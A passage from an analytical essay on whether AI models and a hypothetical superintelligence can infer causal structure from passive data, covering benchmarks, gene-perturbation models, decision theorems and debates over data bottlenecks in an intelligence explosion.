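Roy and Parbhoo claim a stronger result, that training on examples, training on preferences and learning from a prompt all face a provable limit in causal discovery. Their proof treats a model as a fixed function φ that turns each input into a list of features, and a list of weights w that turns the features into a score. The size of w is at most B and the size of any φ is at most κ. If two inputs have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores differ by at most

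Bκ√(2δ).

When two long descriptions of causal graphs differ in a few words, δ is tiny, so their scores are nearly equal. With κ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the scores can differ by 1 only if B is at least 71.

This short geometrical argument proves less than Roy and Parbhoo claim. It applies only if training leaves the features almost unchanged, which they assume of real language models but do not demonstrate. It is also not specific to causation, since the same bound would apply to two long sums that differ in one digit. They estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so the required B grows only in proportion to that number, which makes the task harder but not impossible. The proof also needs the two feature lists to have equal length. Two lists that point the same way but differ in length have δ = 0, and their scores can still differ.

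Roy and Parbhoo's proposed workaround keeps the model frozen. The model reads the stated correlations and proposes up to eight graphs. A program then picks a question that separates them, such as whether variable C would change if someone set A. The model answers, and the program shifts probability towards the graphs that agree with the answer. They prove that this finds the true graph quickly if the model answers correctly more than half the time. With eight candidates and their assumed error rate of 10%, the theorem guarantees at least a 20% chance of finding the true graph in one round. But a single yes-or-no answer cannot in general pick one graph out of eight.

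The larger problem is the assumption that the answers are reliable. Roy and Parbhoo say that such an answer has the same logical content as a physical experiment. Their example is a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C. They say these are not Markov equivalent, but the graphs are equivalent, so the stated correlations are the same for both. The model therefore gives the same answers, or the same mixture of answers, whichever graph is true. If the two graphs are equally likely, it is right half the time about whether setting A changes C. An experiment would give the right answer because its result depends on the graph.

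The answer is not a memory in this case either, since the letters refer to nothing that anyone has studied. With real names, it could be a memory of someone's experiment, as reliable as that experiment and the model's recall of it. If the mechanism had changed since the training data were collected, the frozen model's answer would not reflect a change that a new experiment would show.

The method raised scores on Corr2Cause, from 34 to 93 for the strongest model, GLM-5.1. This is probably because it breaks a logic puzzle into small steps and leaves the graph operations to a program. The method's results on larger graphs are hard to interpret. Roy and Parbhoo report 83% or 86% accuracy for the same model, depending on the table. By their description, the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

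### Predicting what happens when someone changes a gene

In cell biology, researchers can check a model's causal predictions against real experiments. Biologists have measured gene activity in tens of millions of single cells, mostly without intervening on them. Several groups trained large models on these measurements, hoping the models would learn how genes regulate one another and could predict the effects of switching a gene on or off. One model, scGPT, learned from about 33 million cells.

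Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five such models, and two other deep-learning models, with deliberately simple baselines in *Nature Methods* in 2025. One test used data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. For each pair, one simple baseline added the effects of raising each gene alone. If raising the first gene changes a third gene's activity by 0.5 and raising the second changes it by 0.3, the baseline predicts a change of 0.8. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this baseline.

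Adding the effects of two separate changes cannot predict *interactions*, where the two changes together have an effect other than that sum. Interactions are the reason to test pairs, but none of the models was better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change from normal cells.

They also tested the models on genes that had not been changed in any of the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every new change would have the average effect of the changes in the training data. Features learned from the atlases helped a linear model only slightly more than random numbers did. Describing each gene by the measured effects of turning it down in a different cell line helped consistently. In this test, experiments in another population were more useful than a far larger collection of mostly passive records.

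The result does not show that atlases contain no causal information, since a better model might extract more of it. Later work has questioned how to score the predictions. Ramon Viñas Torné and co-authors found that cells with an altered gene often differ from untreated cells in ways, such as stress, that have little to do with which gene was altered. Predicting the average change therefore scores well without any knowledge of the particular gene. Henry Miller and co-authors argued in a preprint of late 2025 that common measures can barely distinguish an excellent prediction from the average, and that deep-learning models do beat the average on better-calibrated measures. That answers part of the criticism, but the average is easier to beat than the linear model that used another cell line's experiments.

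Some developers have also trained models on experiments. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released State, a model that learned its predictions from over 100 million cells in which researchers had changed a gene or applied a drug or signal. Arc reported that State outperformed simple baselines on large data sets. Its main task was to predict the effect of a known change in a new type of cell, which is a problem of transport between populations. Predicting the effect of a change that nobody has made in any cell is harder, and neither the atlases nor the existing experiments contain a direct answer.

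## Whether a superintelligence could do without experiments

The gene-activity models did badly at predicting the effects of changes that nobody had made before, but a far more intelligent system might learn more from the same record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala turns this into the question of how much better than humans a system could become at using small amounts of data to predict which actions serve its goals.

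The essayist Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* (2026), imagines sealing a superintelligence in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected. He argues that it could not distinguish certain causal structures, however long it thought, unless it could "leave the room and conduct an intervention". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Passive data leave some causal questions open, whatever the computing power.
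2. Existing text and data are passive.
3. The questions left open include ones that matter for action.
4. No justified assumption closes the gap.

Therefore a superintelligence must experiment to answer questions that matter.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because new passive observations sometimes help as much as an experiment. Physicists explained the missing solar neutrinos with a better detector, without intervening on the Sun. Experiments can't settle every question either. In Raye's own example, quantum mechanics, rival accounts of what the world is like make identical predictions, so no intervention could distinguish them. The premises support the weaker conclusion that the system needs data from outside the room.

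### What the theorems establish

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example of a limit that intelligence cannot remove. If someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female, no conceivable mind could deduce the sex of the third from that statement. The causal hierarchy theorem sets a limit of the same kind if hidden variables may influence anything and the equations may have any form.

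That "if" matters because other classes of model give different results. For example, an investigator who knows that all common causes have been recorded, that effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed can recover the whole causal graph from passive data. The first premise is therefore proven for an investigator who can rule out almost nothing, but for anyone else its truth depends on which assumptions they are entitled to make.

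The theorem also assumes a fixed list of recorded variables, so "any quantity of data" means any number of cases described by those same variables. A superintelligence with every record ever made would have an enormous number of variables. For example, a symptom missing from a clinic's prescription list may appear in the nurses' notes. Some causes would still be hidden, but fewer than before.

### Experiments already on record

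The second premise is false as stated, because the written record includes other people's experiments. A weaker premise is still true, namely that the only experiments in the record are those somebody chose to run and report, which leaves many questions open.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from other people's experiments. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it went on to predict many that nobody had measured. In a LessWrong post, bturtel cites AlphaFold alongside AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, to argue that exceeding human knowledge requires exploration and feedback from reality. AlphaZero fits this argument well, but AlphaFold is a poor example because it did no exploring.

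One reply to bturtel's post argues that nobody has compared all the collected data with one another, so they very probably contain patterns that no human has found. The results on combining studies support this, because a reader of every study could search for combinations that identify new effects. Raye concedes at the end of his essay that better use of the information already on Earth could produce vast amounts of new knowledge.

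### How much causal knowledge action requires

An agent can sometimes act well knowing only the range of effects an action might have, rather than the exact effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

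Their example is GPS, whose engineers prepared for Einstein's theory to be either right or wrong. An early test satellite carried a relativistic correction that controllers could switch on after launch. But the controllers still had to compare the satellite's clock with clocks on the ground to learn which setting was right, so preparing for both outcomes only postponed the test.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that supports the opposite side. The theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment, but the decision does not change the environment, as when a forecaster places a bet. Somebody then intervenes on the environment, perhaps choosing at random between several interventions. The agent knows what the change was but gets no practice under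 the new conditions. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, one can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff from its decisions, including variables it never observes. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a random member of the walking population will sleep well tonight.

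1. With probability q, everyone has to walk. Otherwise, alarms keep everyone awake and nobody sleeps well.
2. Let p be the share who would sleep well if everyone walked. The overall chance of good sleep is then qp.
3. The best bet switches from "badly" to "well" when qp passes one half, which happens at q = 1/(2p).

In model A, where walking helps, p is 0.8 and the best bet switches at q = 0.625. In model B, where sleep influences walking, p is 0.5 and it is never better to bet on good sleep. Someone who sees only the bets can work out p from the switching point, so whatever produces correct bets must contain that number in some form, though it need not contain anything like a causal diagram.

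An observer can learn p approximately from the bets of a near-optimal agent. If the agent's bets can be correct up to 10 percentage points less often than the best possible bets, the agent can switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69 in model A, and the observer's estimate of p falls between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

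So the limit on what an agent can know also limits how well it can act. An agent trained only on the walking table cannot bet well after every intervention, because the table fits several values of p. Richens and Everitt make the general point that if a predictor's training data do not identify the causal model, no training method can produce an agent that adapts to all these changes.

However, Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to agents that can adapt to every local change to every variable. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, but real doctors adapt to some wards and not others. Richens and Everitt expect that agents with narrower abilities need only part of the causal model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent can choose the actions with the best immediate results without learning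 how its actions change the environment. A superintelligence could therefore manage a narrow task in a stable setting with correlations, but long plans in a changing world would require much more causal knowledge.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the best-known claim that a superintelligence could use reasoning in place of experiments. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code that transmits pictures. The first picture takes about seven weeks to arrive and holds half a megabyte. The people of this world, whose average IQ is 140, spend ten years on each picture. After a few pictures, they have worked out the physics of the universe that sent the message.

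Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be actively considering it, though "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that there is a limit, since each new bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but he puts it far above anything the people in the story achieve.

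A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed reply. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side at the same rate without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against universal attraction. The apples do attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder than this attraction. Cavendish needed equipment that shut out such disturbances.

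The frames also fit too many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Einstein based general relativity on the fact that an observer in a small sealed cabin cannot tell uniform acceleration from gravity. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, so the process that made them involved no gravity.

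Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims that the system would consider general relativity, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that it would think the theory likely. A mind that generates millions of theories will probably generate the right one, but that does not help it act until something singles the theory out. Half a megabyte of data is enough to choose between an astronomical number of theories, but only if they predict different pictures. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is not correlated with.

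### Should a reasoner expect a simple world?

Yudkowsky's claim draws on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. If the true program is ten bits longer than a rival that predicts the same passive data, it starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and that ratio stays the same until an intervention distinguishes them.

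An ideal reasoner should therefore rely on short descriptions only if the world tends to have them. Physics gives good evidence that it does, since a few equations cover an immense range of observations. Raye objects that almost all strings of bits have no description shorter than themselves, and concludes that subjects such as history and ecology resist compression. The theorem is correct, but it does not determine which strings the world produces. His conclusion is still partly right, because living things carry the results of many accidents. A reasoner would be wrong, for example, to expect a short law for which receptor a drug binds to.

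Simplicity is more useful when a reasoner applies it to the whole record at once. Models A and B of the walking table are equally simple in isolation. But a program that also had to reproduce all of medicine and physiology would already describe how exercise affects the body, and one of the two models would probably fit that description with fewer additions. This is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise, though nobody can run the calculation.

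It would be unfair to reject causal conclusions from passive observation just because they rest on unproven assumptions, since randomized trials rest on one too. To an observer who records everything, including the experimenter's coin tosses, a randomized trial is just more passive data, and some model in which a hidden cause affects both the tosses and the recoveries fits it perfectly. Researchers dismiss that model because nothing known links coins to recoveries. This is a judgement about the world, like the judgement that no gene could account for the link between smoking and lung cancer. A superintelligence could make many such judgements, probably better than people do. But an observational study usually needs several, about things like why people take up walking, while randomization needs only one, about a device chosen because its workings are well understood.

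Researchers have begun to test what a system can discover from old text. *Introducing talkie* describes a language model trained only on text from before 1931, and proposes checking whether such models can arrive at later inventions. It repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a small model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer gave it the observations that overturned classical physics and asked it to explain why the old theories fail. It scored 0.58 on the developer's test. The score is little evidence that the model can make discoveries, because someone who knew the answer had picked out the important observations. A fair test would require the model to find them among everything else written at the time.

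### Simulation from known laws

A system that already knew the laws could calculate the result of an intervention instead of performing it. The reply to bturtel suggests that simulation from known physics, chemistry and biology could answer many questions that people know how to investigate but have never asked. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. This works partly because engineers vary uncertain quantities, such as friction, so the controller learns to handle a range of values.

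Simulating a human body is harder for two reasons. Physicists know the equations for its electrons and nuclei well enough, but they can't solve them exactly. Describing the quantum state of 300 particles with two states each can take more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe, so researchers use approximations that they have to check against experiments. The equations also need starting values, such as how much of each protein a patient's cells contain, which differ between people and have to be measured.

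For chaotic systems such as the weather, the starting values matter even more. If small errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that humans may be far from reaching them.

### What a test costs in different fields

The sealed room is a thought experiment. Any system that people use already intervenes in the world by acting. For example, a chatbot that randomly gave each of a million users one of two explanations of a diet, and later asked whether they had kept to it, would have run a very large trial. Even inside the room, an AI system could experiment on programs by running them, editing them and running them again. It is therefore more useful to ask how much time and resources each experiment takes, which varies enormously between fields.

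| Field | How to find out whether an idea works | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prove it | Computing |
| Board games | Play against a copy, using the known rules | Computing |
| Software | Run the program | Computing, unless the question is how users will react |
| Driving | Drive in simulation and on real roads | Safety on the roads |
| Drugs against ageing | Give them to people and wait | The length of human lives |

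Mathematics needs no data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* notes that every provable statement is provable before anyone starts work, but still predicts a limit on how fast any mind could find the proofs. Board games are nearly as easy to study without experiments because their rules provide a perfect simulator. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AlphaZero needed only four hours of training to master chess. Self-driving cars, developed with a similar method, have taken decades because safety limits how fast each version can learn. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. It could look for earlier signs, such as changes in the blood, but it would have to assume that those changes predict longer life.

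Human experts show the same pattern. Sotala reproduces a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while psychiatrists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon learn whether they were right. A parole officer gets no such practice, and even a more intelligent one would have no record of how a prisoner who was refused parole would have behaved.

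### Would the need for data slow an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI research, so that each generation arrives faster than the last. People who disagree about whether a shortage of data would slow it down are mostly arguing about how much a system must learn from contact with the world, rather than about causal identification.

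Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking can replace much of that contact. They concede that very fast thinkers would spend most of their time waiting for results, just as a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback would still take 1.2 hours in a car ten times as fast. But such thinkers could find quicker tests, run many tests in parallel, or notice that old observations already contain the answer. Engineers already behave this way with space probes, which they plan with great care and fill with instruments because they cannot cheaply launch another. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein, whose theory explained Mercury's orbit years before the eclipse observations of 1919. They conclude that the constraint is real but much weaker than it seems. The Einstein example supports their case less than they suggest, since the record he inherited already included precise experiments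 on light and on falling bodies.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the first stage of the explosion would happen inside data centres, where AI systems can work directly on the thing they are improving. They would design a learning method that needs as little data as a human does. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method that learned chess can also learn Go, so a method developed on digital tasks should carry over to physical ones. For each job, 1,000 people wearing cameras could then supply 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought concedes that data shortages may delay the automation of AI research, but would be surprised if, after that, they more than doubled the length of the explosion.

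Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this view is mistaken because the data for most tasks do not exist. The internet holds plenty of writing about negotiating or running a company but almost no record of the steps involved, and he compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the exception, because writing the text is the task. He thinks simulation cannot supply the missing data, since people reveal what they want only when they respond to a real offer. An isolated AI would get better at its own tests but not at the real task, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Reed still expects superintelligence to arrive, but through slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

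The other sceptics in Transformer's article have more practical concerns. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce human experts and rushing it produces "slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Others say models cannot generate realistic data about messy environments until they have learned from such data. Transformer's article concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. One expects the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research, and the other expects a delay of perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

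Part of the disagreement is over whether each step of progress includes a wait that cannot be shortened. Forethought argues that a data shortage would lengthen every step by the same proportion. If steps of 12, 6 and 3 months became 18, 9 and 4.5, progress would still accelerate. But if each step also needed a three-month trial in the outside world, the steps would take 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could take less than three. Forethought's version seems right for improvements that a data centre can test by itself. A fixed wait is more realistic for medicine and for much of what companies and governments do, although running trials in parallel would reduce the number of waits.

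Camera recordings of people at work are passive data, which creates a problem that more efficient learning would not solve. In the clinic where a symptom guides prescriptions, the physicians keep 44% of their patients alive. If the camera misses the symptom, a system that prescribes as often as they do, but cannot tell which patients to treat, keeps about 36% alive. A system that relies on the raw survival rates and treats everyone keeps 25% alive. More hours of recording would not correct either mistake. The system would have to record the symptom, ask the physicians how they decide, or run a trial.
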